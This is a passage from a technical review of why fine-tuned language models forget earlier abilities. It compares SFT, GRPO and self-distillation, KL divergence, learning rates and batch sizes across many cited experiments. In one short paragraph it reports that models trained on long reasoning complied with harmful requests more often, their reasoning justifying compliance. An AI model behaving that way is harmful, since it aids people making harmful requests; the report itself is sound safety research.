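| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

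Measures of change in the network's outputs were clearly better predictors of forgetting than most measures of change inside it. Some networks did not forget despite large changes in their weights, while others forgot after small ones. The Fisher-weighted measure, which is close to the forgetting risk in Lai and colleagues' theory, predicted forgetting much less well than KL. These results all come from one small network, so the ranking could differ in a language model.

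The table leaves out sparsity, the share of weights that training does not change, because it depended on how the computer stores numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning changes only part of a network even when every weight can be updated. That could explain retention, since unchanged weights keep what they store. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their runs came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The weight changes were also full rank for every method, so reinforcement learning did not limit them to a few directions.

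According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored number. Many training programs keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the two copies in a 30-billion-parameter model across five reinforcement learning set-ups. Between one synchronisation and the next, fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights did.

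The two training methods still differ when weights are rounded. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a count designed for bfloat16 and finds that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT typically left between 0.6% and 18.8%. Reinforcement learning takes smaller steps, which alone can produce this difference in the stored weights, so the difference does not show that reinforcement learning confines its updates to a small subnetwork.

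### A correlation of 0.52

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smallest models, using 100 test prompts per task to estimate the KL divergence. The table shows the divergence and the average drop, in points, on tasks outside training.

| Model and method | Instructions: KL, drop | MMLU: KL, drop | Countdown: KL, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4, 6.9 | 39.3, 34.6 | 796.7, 25.3 |
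| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1, 26.2 | 48.4, 28.9 | 1254.7, 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 2.6, 1.6 | 4.1, 0.3 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 14.0 | 896.1, 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8, 6.2 | 9.2, 11.9 | 846.6, 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 1.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every case, as the law predicts. Across all 18 runs, however, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a straight line. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship is "still not fully understood".

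Much of this weakness comes from pooling the three tasks. Divergences in the hundreds are almost certainly sums over whole answers, and the values for Countdown are on a different scale from the others. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. The law therefore works better for comparing runs on the same task than for comparing runs across tasks. For example, GRPO moved Llama 27 times as far on Countdown as on instructions but caused no more forgetting.

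The correlations within each task also depend heavily on the gap between GRPO and the two forms of SFT. Comparing only Self-SFT with SFT is a harder test. In both models, the method with the larger divergence caused more forgetting on instructions but less on MMLU and Countdown. The curve relating divergence to forgetting would also have to differ between model families, because Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU at a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost 0.3 points after GRPO at a divergence of 4.1.

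Self-SFT shows that real training can end up far from the oracle. It trains on the starting model's own successful answers, which is how the theorem constructs the closest successful distribution. If the starting model succeeded half the time on every prompt, that distribution would be at a KL divergence of 0.69 in the direction the theorem uses. The divergences measured in the other direction were 52.4 and 25.0 on instructions. The two directions are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the models moved well past that distribution, probably by memorising the few sampled answers to each prompt. Training on answers close to the starting model is evidently not enough if it raises their probabilities too far.

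### Negative correlations after training on documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the law on models that learned new facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 5,000 synthetic news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents. They then correlated the average KL per token on the training text with the fall in IFEval and MATH scores, using six fine-tuned models for each correlation.

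| Model | Training text | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, so in those cases models that moved further tended to forget less. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that six points are very few. The 95% interval for a correlation of −0.55 is about −0.94 to +0.47, which includes zero but excludes 0.84, the correlation that an $R^2$ of 0.71 would imply for a straight line. These results are therefore hard to reconcile with a law that is equally strong everywhere, but compatible with a weaker one.

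These results also test the original claim only indirectly, because none of the models was trained with reinforcement learning and the KL was measured on documents instead of the models' answers to prompts. A model can't learn that a fact has changed without changing its predictions on text that states the new fact, so some of the measured distance was unavoidable.

One method in the same experiments allows a more direct test because it added a KL penalty to fine-tuning. If distance on the training data caused forgetting, penalising it should help. When Qwen2.5-3B learned the news passages, its MATH score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty but only to 36.2 with it, although the penalised model also learned fewer of the new facts. The penalty did little for Qwen2.5-7B, whose score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without it and to 27.6 with it. Llama's IFEval score was slightly lower with the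 penalty (64.9) than without it (68.1).

A single distance also can't predict which ability will decline. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages, Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.4 points on MATH and 14.9 on IFEval, but less than 2 on BBH and GPQA. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the largest losses came in the skills that post-training had improved most. The correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was at least 0.83 for three of the four models they tested and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Mathematics was one of the skills prone to large losses, which is a reason to test it after instruction training even when the model remains close to its starting point.

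### Circuits that survive a larger distance

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same kind of chemistry questions that Shenfeld and colleagues used, first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. They found that the model after reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence from the original than the SFT model did, but retained more of its earlier abilities.

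They looked for the reason in the model's circuits, the internal parts that work together to produce an answer. Their method replaces the activity of individual attention heads, the units of self-attention, with activity from an altered question, and searches for a small set of heads whose replacement changes the answer. The original model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original ones.

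The circuits cover about half of the model's heads, so they would overlap substantially by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT model's overlap is only 6 points above chance, while the other model's is about 17 points above. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search finds different heads each time. Running the search twice on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

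A more basic problem with the experiment as a test of the KL law is that the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, so its distance from the original model includes the effects of both stages. Better retention would show that reinforcement learning repaired some of the damage from SFT, but not that it does less damage from the same starting point. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also describe measuring KL on the retention tests rather than on the new task, and they don't report the KL values. The larger distance doesn't contradict the bound for old tasks either, because that bound only sets a maximum on how much a model can forget.

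### On-policy training that moves too far

If distance matters more than the source of the data, a method that trains on the model's own answers should still cause forgetting if it moves the model far enough from its starting point. On-policy self-distillation is one such method. The model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that is also given a correct solution or other feedback acts as the teacher. Training moves the model's prediction at every token towards the teacher's.

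In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared self-distillation with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Self-distillation with a fixed teacher learned mathematics faster, reaching 56.4% compared with GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%. With a continuously updated teacher, the model collapsed after the third task. The GRPO-trained model finished the sequence scoring above the starting model in every category.

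The paper's theorem explains how on-policy training can take a longer route than necessary. Let $P_B$ be the distribution that the teacher's token-by-token targets produce, and let $Q^\dagger$ be the closest distribution to the starting model $P_0$ with the same success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}[P_B\,\|\,P_0] - \mathrm{KL}[Q^\dagger\,\|\,P_0] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_B}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[B(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,q^\dagger(\cdot \mid h_t)\big] \ge 0,$$

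where $h_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $B$ and $q^\dagger$ are the two distributions' predictions for the next token. In the digit example, a teacher that has seen "8" in the solution would pull the model towards "8", at an excess cost of up to 1.61.

This is good evidence that on-policy data alone do not guarantee retention. It is weaker evidence for the KL law, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues assume the law when they conclude that more distance will cause more forgetting. They show that self-distillation changed the weights and the content of the answers more than GRPO did, but they do not plot forgetting against KL.

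### What the law would predict for instruction training

The law predicts little forgetting from reinforcement learning on constraints as long as the model already meets most of them. A model that starts with success probability $p$ needs a KL of at least $-\log p$, in the theorem's direction, to reach perfect success. Before its hindsight replay training, Llama-3.2-3B succeeded on 71.2% of IFEval prompts and 23.8% of IFBench prompts. If every prompt in a test were equally hard, the minimum KL would be 0.34 for IFEval and 1.44 for IFBench. Training on constraints that the model rarely meets should therefore carry a higher risk of forgetting, and SFT on another model's answers should carry a higher risk still.

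Training a model to follow some constraints moves it far from the starting model, even though the constraints seem unrelated to reasoning. If each word in a 60-word advertisement has an independent 10% chance of being followed by a comma, the starting model avoids commas only 0.2% of the time. Training it never to use them then moves it a distance of at least $-60\log 0.9 = 6.3$. For a word limit that the model already meets 80% of the time, the minimum distance is 0.22. Taken literally, the law predicts that the comma ban will damage mathematics much more than the word limit will. That seems doubtful, because a model could learn to drop commas only when a user asks for it. Comparing a training run on each constraint would be a good test of whether distance matters regardless of what has changed.

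Chen and colleagues appear to provide the only available figures for reinforcement learning on instructions alone. Llama had a divergence of 2.6 and dropped 1.6 points, while Qwen had a divergence of 1.5 and dropped 0.6 points. Both runs used a KL penalty at least 50 times as strong as those in the hindsight replay and VerIF experiments, whose models may therefore have moved further from their starting points. No study seems to have compared distance from the starting model with mathematics and knowledge scores across the instruction-only runs.

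The measurement would take little compute, since it needs only the starting model's answers to a few hundred instructions and the probability that each version of the model gives to those answers. The VerIF models are public, so anyone could do this without further training. But their scores outside the training task hardly fell, so they can't be used to test a law about forgetting. A useful study would add longer runs and SFT on the same instructions, and would report KL per token as well as per answer so that long answers don't dominate. It should also measure KL on mathematics problems. If that predicted the losses in mathematics and KL on the instructions did not, developers would have to monitor the abilities they want to keep as well as the training task.

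## Learning rate and batch size as causes of forgetting

SFT and reinforcement learning runs usually differ in the size of their training steps as well as in their data. Chen and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, probably with an SFT learning rate ten times their GRPO rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated parts of that comparison with gentler SFT settings, and most of the forgetting disappeared.

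The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the weights. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples that contribute to one update. In its simplest form, an update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_k),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Adam rescales the gradient so that a typical weight moves by roughly $\eta$ at each step. Two passes through $N$ examples take $2N/B$ updates, so a smaller batch means more updates. Learning rates are small numbers with a standard shorthand, in which 5e-5 means 0.00005.

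### Similar gains, different losses

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use, or American bar exam questions. They then tested nine older abilities: coding, IFEval, MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and two safety tests. For each task, they ran SFT with three random seeds for every combination of seven learning rates (5e-6 to 1e-4) and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64).

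The same sweep was run for self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model with an example solution in its prompt.

An initial comparison on tool use, which included six tests of older abilities, shows how much the training settings matter. The last two columns both show results for SFT on the same data.

| Test | Before | 1e-5, batch 16 | 5e-5, batch 64 |
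|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (trained) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Average of the six older abilities | 65.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |

The model trained with the gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is a single example. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have chosen the second setting and lost almost half of the model's IFEval score to get one more tool-use example right.

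In the full sweep, Joshi and colleagues chose settings in two ways, by the highest gain alone and by the highest value of gain minus drop. Each cell below gives the gain, then the average drop across all nine older abilities.

| Task | Method | Chosen for gain minus drop | Chosen for gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6, 1.4 | 36.8, 8.5 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0, 3.2 | 38.3, 6.4 |
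| Tool use | SFT | 28.5, 2.8 | same setting |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5, 2.1 | same setting |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3, 9.9 | same setting |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7, 5.4 | 26.8, 8.5 |

On chemistry, choosing SFT settings for gain alone added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of forgetting. SDFT had the same problem on the bar exam, where the last 0.1 points of gain came with a 3.1-point loss on other tasks.

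Choosing settings carefully doesn't always keep SFT from causing substantial forgetting. SFT did about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but when the model was trained on the bar exam, the best SFT setting still lost 9.9 points on earlier abilities, compared with 5.4 for SDFT. If the developer allows a drop of at most 3 points, SFT gains only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while SDFT gains 18.5.

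Smaller batches also seemed to help. At learning rates too low to cause severe forgetting, models trained with a batch size of 16 usually learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. The smaller batch size probably helped by allowing more updates. Adding a third pass at a low rate helped slightly, but did not match the best gains from higher rates.

### The GRPO comparison, run again

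Joshi and colleagues also retrained Chen and colleagues' two Llama models on the same MMLU and instruction-following data. They took the original SFT learning rates, 5e-5 for the larger model and 1e-4 for the smaller, from the published training script. The gentler settings used smaller batches and learning rates between 5e-6 and 2e-5. For GRPO they used a rate of 5e-6, based on the best evidence they could find about the original runs. Each table cell again shows the gain and the drop.

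| Trained task | Model | SFT, original setting | SFT, gentler setting | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3, 33.0 | 12.1, −0.6 | 12.0, 1.2 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.3, 24.0 | 6.2, 2.7 | 8.7, 0.1 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6, 25.9 | 18.2, 1.6 | 21.4, 2.0 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3, 20.8 | 24.6, 3.9 | 21.6, 0.3 |

When the larger model trained on MMLU, changing only the learning rate and batch size turned a 33-point loss into a slight improvement. With the new settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused no more forgetting than GRPO did.

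The instruction-following results are the most relevant to constraint training, and they are more mixed. In the larger model, gentler SFT forgot about as little as GRPO but learned 3 points less. In the smaller model, it learned 3 points more than GRPO but also forgot 3.6 points more. GRPO therefore kept some advantage, but a far smaller one than it had over SFT with the original settings. Each drop is an average over five tests, so the drop in mathematics could have been larger or smaller.

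These four comparisons are narrower than the main sweep, which did not include instruction training. Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at only one setting per task and model, so the models might have learned more or forgotten more at another learning rate.

### What is left of the on-policy explanation

With a suitable learning rate, SFT on the same off-policy data learned the task without severe forgetting. Evidently, off-policy data alone are not enough to cause severe forgetting, and on-policy data are not necessary for retention, at least on MMLU, chemistry and tool use.

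Training on the model's own answers could still help when the update steps are large. Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting in their Qwen models by having the model write fresh SFT answers before each pass. In the learning-rate sweep, SDFT also had a wider range of rates between mild and severe forgetting than SFT did, and it caused less forgetting at the highest rates. This helps developers who can't test every ability the model might lose, though Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation as SFT.

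Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the two causes more cleanly. They trained a small Llama model to imitate a larger one's predictions on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The larger model made these predictions on answers written either by itself or by the small model. Everything else stayed the same, which is impossible when comparing SFT with GRPO.

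At a learning rate of 1e-5, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, regardless of who wrote the training answers. At 5e-5, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's in nearly every comparison. However, training on the student's answers did help it solve harder versions of the task.

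The learning rate also explained how many weights changed. At the lower rate, 85 to 90% of the weights changed by less than 0.000001, compared with 52 to 60% at the higher rate. This is further evidence that the sparse updates in reinforcement learning come from small steps. But the experiment used a teacher's predictions instead of a reward, so it doesn't rule out some protection against forgetting that is specific to GRPO.

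### Why larger steps forget more

The damage seems to depend on the size of the individual steps. Less training doesn't explain the MMLU result for the larger Llama model. The gentler run took eight times as many steps, each a fifth as large, so their combined length was 1.6 times that of the original run's steps. The model also learned more in the gentler run.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in four base models with 1 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations at several learning rates, then compared versions that fit the data equally well. Those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from where they started.

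To see why, Rofin and colleagues measured what happened part of the way along individual updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance travelled, but the loss fell by less and less. If $\alpha$ is the distance and $\ell(\alpha)$ the loss there, the cost of each unit of improvement is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0)-\ell(\alpha)},$$

which rises with $\alpha$. Suppose the loss falls by $2\alpha-\alpha^2$. A step of 0.5 improves it by 0.75, at a cost of 0.67 per unit, while a step of 1 improves it by 1, at a cost of 1 per unit. A model that takes the larger steps will have drifted 50% further for the same improvement.

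Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, reach a similar conclusion from a bound. Under their assumptions, if training improves the model's fit to the new data by a fixed amount $\Delta$, its fit to old data worsens by at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so even very gentle training can cause some forgetting. In their experiments on medical calculations and product search, a rate of 1e-6 usually preserved general ability with little loss on the new task, but not always.

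A second bound might explain why on-policy training tolerates larger steps. Under this bound, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per example to which the model assigns very low probability. A quarter as many such tokens would allow steps twice as large, and a model's own answers contain few of them. Consistent with the bound, Lin, Wang and colleagues found that training on short labels alone, which contain fewer unlikely tokens than written reasoning, tolerated a learning rate of 5e-6. They did not test the bound on reinforcement learning.

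Step size and distance from the starting model may be parts of the same explanation for forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher SFT learning rate made the KL divergence from the base model grow faster. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the weights had moved nor the training loss gave warning of severe forgetting. They do not report trying KL divergence, which predicted forgetting much better than weight distance in the digit experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues.

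A small learning rate can also leave the new task only partly learned. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary SFT on Galician text lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on four general tests by 14.3 points, and a small learning rate reduced that drop to 0.7 points. But the trained model's win rate against the original in Galician also fell, from 89.0% to 77.5%.

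### Written answers suffer most

Joshi and colleagues measured much larger losses on tests that require a written response than on tests with fixed options. At the highest learning rate, scores on the written tests (IFEval, coding, MATH and the two safety tests) fell by 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and method, while scores on the fixed-option tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA) fell by 3 to 8. After SFT on the bar exam, at the setting chosen to maximize gain minus drop, the MATH score fell from 72.3 to 52.9, while the MMLU score hardly changed.

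This suggests that the models kept most of their knowledge but got worse at producing usable answers. But small errors also add up over a long solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and training lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 82% to 67%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question that needs a single judgement would barely change.

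The two groups also test different abilities, so the format may not be the only reason for the gap. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats. If a model can't write a correct solution to a MATH problem but can still pick the right one from a list, it has probably kept much of the mathematics.

A stable MMLU score after instruction training is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its reasoning ability. The hindsight replay and VerIF results are more reassuring because their mathematics tests required written solutions and scores mostly did not drop.

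### Is a small model too full to learn?

Doubling the model's size did not remove forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their sweep on Qwen2.5-14B, they again found that settings with similar gains on the new task caused very different amounts of forgetting. At the setting chosen for gain minus drop, SFT on the bar exam lowered the larger model's MATH score from 76.2 to 56.6, almost exactly the loss in the 7-billion-parameter model. SDFT lowered it only to 72.2. These results count against the idea that small models forget because they have no room for anything new, since larger models should then forget much less.

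Capacity can still matter in extreme cases. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. One model, first trained on 20 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish without losing English. For another, first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Fine-tuning for both included a KL penalty on text the model itself had generated, to reduce forgetting.

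Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these models could have little capacity left for new skills. But when Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the same kind of penalty almost eliminated forgetting, so this model evidently had enough capacity. All three tests of forgetting were multiple-choice, so they may not have detected damage to written reasoning.

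Their penalty kept the model's predictions close to the original model's on varied text, whereas the usual penalty in reinforcement learning covers only the training prompts. To get this text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a text and let it write, which produced passages on medicine, fairy tales and programming. In the 6-million-parameter models, mixing in such material also made high learning rates safe. Without it, a low rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps.

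Constraint training probably uses very little of a model's capacity. The reward in VerIF has three possible values, so it provides at most 1.6 bits of information per answer, or about 160,000 bits over 200 steps of 512 answers. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough because updates also carry information about the prompts, but the gap is so large that lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause of forgetting.

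Rofin and colleagues suggest another reason heavily trained models might forget more. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model more sensitive to small changes in its weights. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, both sensitivity and forgetting during later training jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. If limited capacity were the whole explanation, forgetting should have grown steadily as the model read more text. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

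### When more training repairs the loss

Stopping training early to limit forgetting can mean stopping when forgetting is at its worst. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, its mathematics performance had improved but its IFEval score had fallen, much as Huan and colleagues had found. With further training, its scores on coding, science and instruction following recovered to above their starting values.

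The table compares three schedules with 640 updates each.

| Test | Base model | 20,480 examples, 1 pass, batch 32 | About 2,500 examples, 8 passes, batch 32 | 20,480 examples, 8 passes, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions worked better than training once on a large set. The best schedule used a learning rate of 5e-5, which had caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. So no single rate is safe or harmful in general. However, Ren, Wang and colleagues found broad losses when they doubled the rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

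Recovery also depended on the model and the data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, while its answers stayed long. Ren, Wang and colleagues think it copied the length of the reasoning without learning how to reason. Model size therefore mattered here, though perhaps not because of storage capacity. Human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score to 52.8, while verified solutions to the same problems, without long reasoning, raised it to 71.7.

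Safety did not recover with the other abilities. After training on long reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often, and their reasoning often justified doing so before they complied. Signs of such justification appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning.

The experiment started from base models, which still had to learn to answer requests, so an instruct model might not recover in the same way. In another comparison with the same number of updates, SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning tests. Ren, Wang and colleagues caution that the two methods used different amounts of total computation and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

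### Learning rates in the instruction-following runs

Reinforcement learning on instructions normally uses much smaller steps than the SFT runs in which models forgot. Several papers report settings that can be compared with those of hindsight replay and VerIF. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describe training on constraints that a program can check. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes training on ordinary user requests, followed by instruction-following tests.

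| Run | Learning rate | Batch | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIF (Peng and colleagues) | 1e-6 | 32 prompts, 16 answers each | best model usually within 200 steps |
| Hindsight replay (Zhang and colleagues) | 1e-6 | 64 prompts | about 1,300 updates |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 1e-6 | 64 prompts, 8 answers each | 1,400 steps |
| *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* | 1e-6 | 512 | up to 400 steps |
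| *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* | 5e-7 or 1e-6 | 1,024 | 3 or 4 passes |
| *LLM-as-a-Tutor* | 5e-6 | 32 prompts, 8 answers each | 3 passes |
| GRPO as re-run by Joshi and colleagues | 5e-6 | 32 | 2 passes |

Most of these rates are at most a fiftieth of the 5e-5 at which Llama-3.1-8B lost 26 points after SFT on instructions. The weights also moved less in total. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives 0.0002 for VerIF and 0.0013 for hindsight replay, compared with about 0.002 for the gentler SFT run on instructions and about 0.005 for the original one. The SFT figures account for the learning rate's gradual decrease during training. All these totals are only upper limits on how far a typical weight moved, because many steps partly cancel out.

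Small steps alone could therefore explain why the models in the hindsight replay and VerIF experiments kept their mathematical ability. Neither experiment varied the learning rate while testing mathematics, so their results can't separate this effect from the benefit of on-policy data. SFT with equally small steps might have preserved mathematical ability just as well, although the models might also have learned less about following constraints.

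How developers choose the learning rate matters as much for reinforcement learning as for SFT. *CFA* (2026), a paper on forgetting in reinforcement learning, sweeps GRPO rates from 1e-6 to 1e-5 and SFT rates from 2e-6 to 2e-5. For each method, it selects the model with the highest reward on the new task before testing other abilities. This can select a rate that causes much more forgetting for a tiny extra gain on the new task, as it did for SDFT on the bar exam.

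## Reinforcement learning runs that do forget

Training on a model's own answers makes forgetting less likely but doesn't prevent it. In experiments from 2026, models forgot after reinforcement learning when the new task contradicted an old habit, when a model learned several tasks in a row, and when later updates undid what the model had learned from earlier ones. None of these models were trained to follow constraints, so applying the results to instruction following is an extrapolation.

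### A rule that contradicts an old one

*CFA* trained four small text-only models on narrow tasks: multiplying two numbers, medical ontology, and extracting search queries. Every model learned its task, and the average score on other benchmarks never fell by more than 0.1 points. The largest relative loss on any single benchmark was 7.2%, when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy fell from 46.1% to 42.8% after the medical training. That 3.3-point drop is within the unpaired margin of error of 3.8 points, and it is the worst of about 40 comparisons. The same model gained 9 points on GSM8K after learning to extract search queries, probably because it changed how it presented its answers.

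The losses were much larger when the training contradicted something the model had already learned. Training on arithmetic with the operator symbols reassigned to different operations lowered GSM8K accuracy from 25.5% to 13.8%, a drop almost four times the margin of error. The team also rewarded a model for answering multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "D", and it developed a strong bias towards D on MMLU. They don't report the size of the bias, but a model that always chose D would score about 25% regardless of what it had learned.

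Their theory separates the two sources of damage. Let $P_0$ pick out the part of a weight change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the model's answers on the new task:

$$\Delta\theta = P_0\,\Delta\theta + (I - P_0)\,\Delta\theta.$$

Learning the new task requires the first part. If an old ability depends on the same directions in the weights, learning the task can damage it, which the team calls interference. Avoiding interference requires either having information about the old ability or accepting less progress on the new task. The second part is a by-product of sampling noise, weight decay and the optimiser. Training can suppress the resulting "collateral drift" without reducing how much the model learns.

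The team's remedy, content-free anchoring, targets only collateral drift. They record the starting model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens, then penalise the model during training for departing from those predictions. In the medical run, this reduced the worst loss from 7.2% to 1.7%, with almost no effect on the new task. The method is not designed to undo the damage from remapped operators, where the new rule conflicts with the old one.

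### Length limits and long derivations

Training a model to follow constraints might conflict with mathematics in a similar way, although this is only a hypothesis. A 60-word limit rewards the model for leaving things out. A ban on certain words could remove "therefore" or "because", and a rule that the response contain only JSON may leave no room for intermediate steps. If a model learned to omit reasoning as a general habit, it would write shorter derivations and probably make more mistakes.

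The prompt states the constraint, however, so the model can learn to be brief only when a user asks for it. With the remapped operators, the model can't tell that a plus sign has changed its meaning unless the prompt explains the change.

The existing evidence is indirect. Nvidia's instruction stage generally shortened its models' reasoning, and their MMLU-Pro scores fell. In *CapTrack* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on instructions had a similar effect, lowering Llama models' reasoning scores by 8.2% and reducing the number of reasoning steps. Neither result separates the effect of restrictive constraints from that of other instruction data.

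A direct test would be to train two copies of the same instruct model with identical reinforcement learning settings. One copy would train only on restrictive constraints, such as maximum lengths, banned words and JSON-only answers, and the other on constraints that leave room for reasoning, such as minimum lengths and required keywords. Both runs should stop at the same gain in instruction following.

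The experimenter would then give both models ordinary maths problems with no constraints in the prompt, and record the number of derivation steps as well as the accuracy. Half the problems should be ones for which the starting model wrote long solutions, and half ones for which it wrote short solutions. With $\Delta$ for the change in accuracy since the start of training, the quantity of interest is

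$$C = \big(\Delta_{\text{long}} - \Delta_{\text{short}}\big)_{\text{restrictive}} - \big(\Delta_{\text{long}} - \Delta_{\text{short}}\big)_{\text{roomy}}.$$

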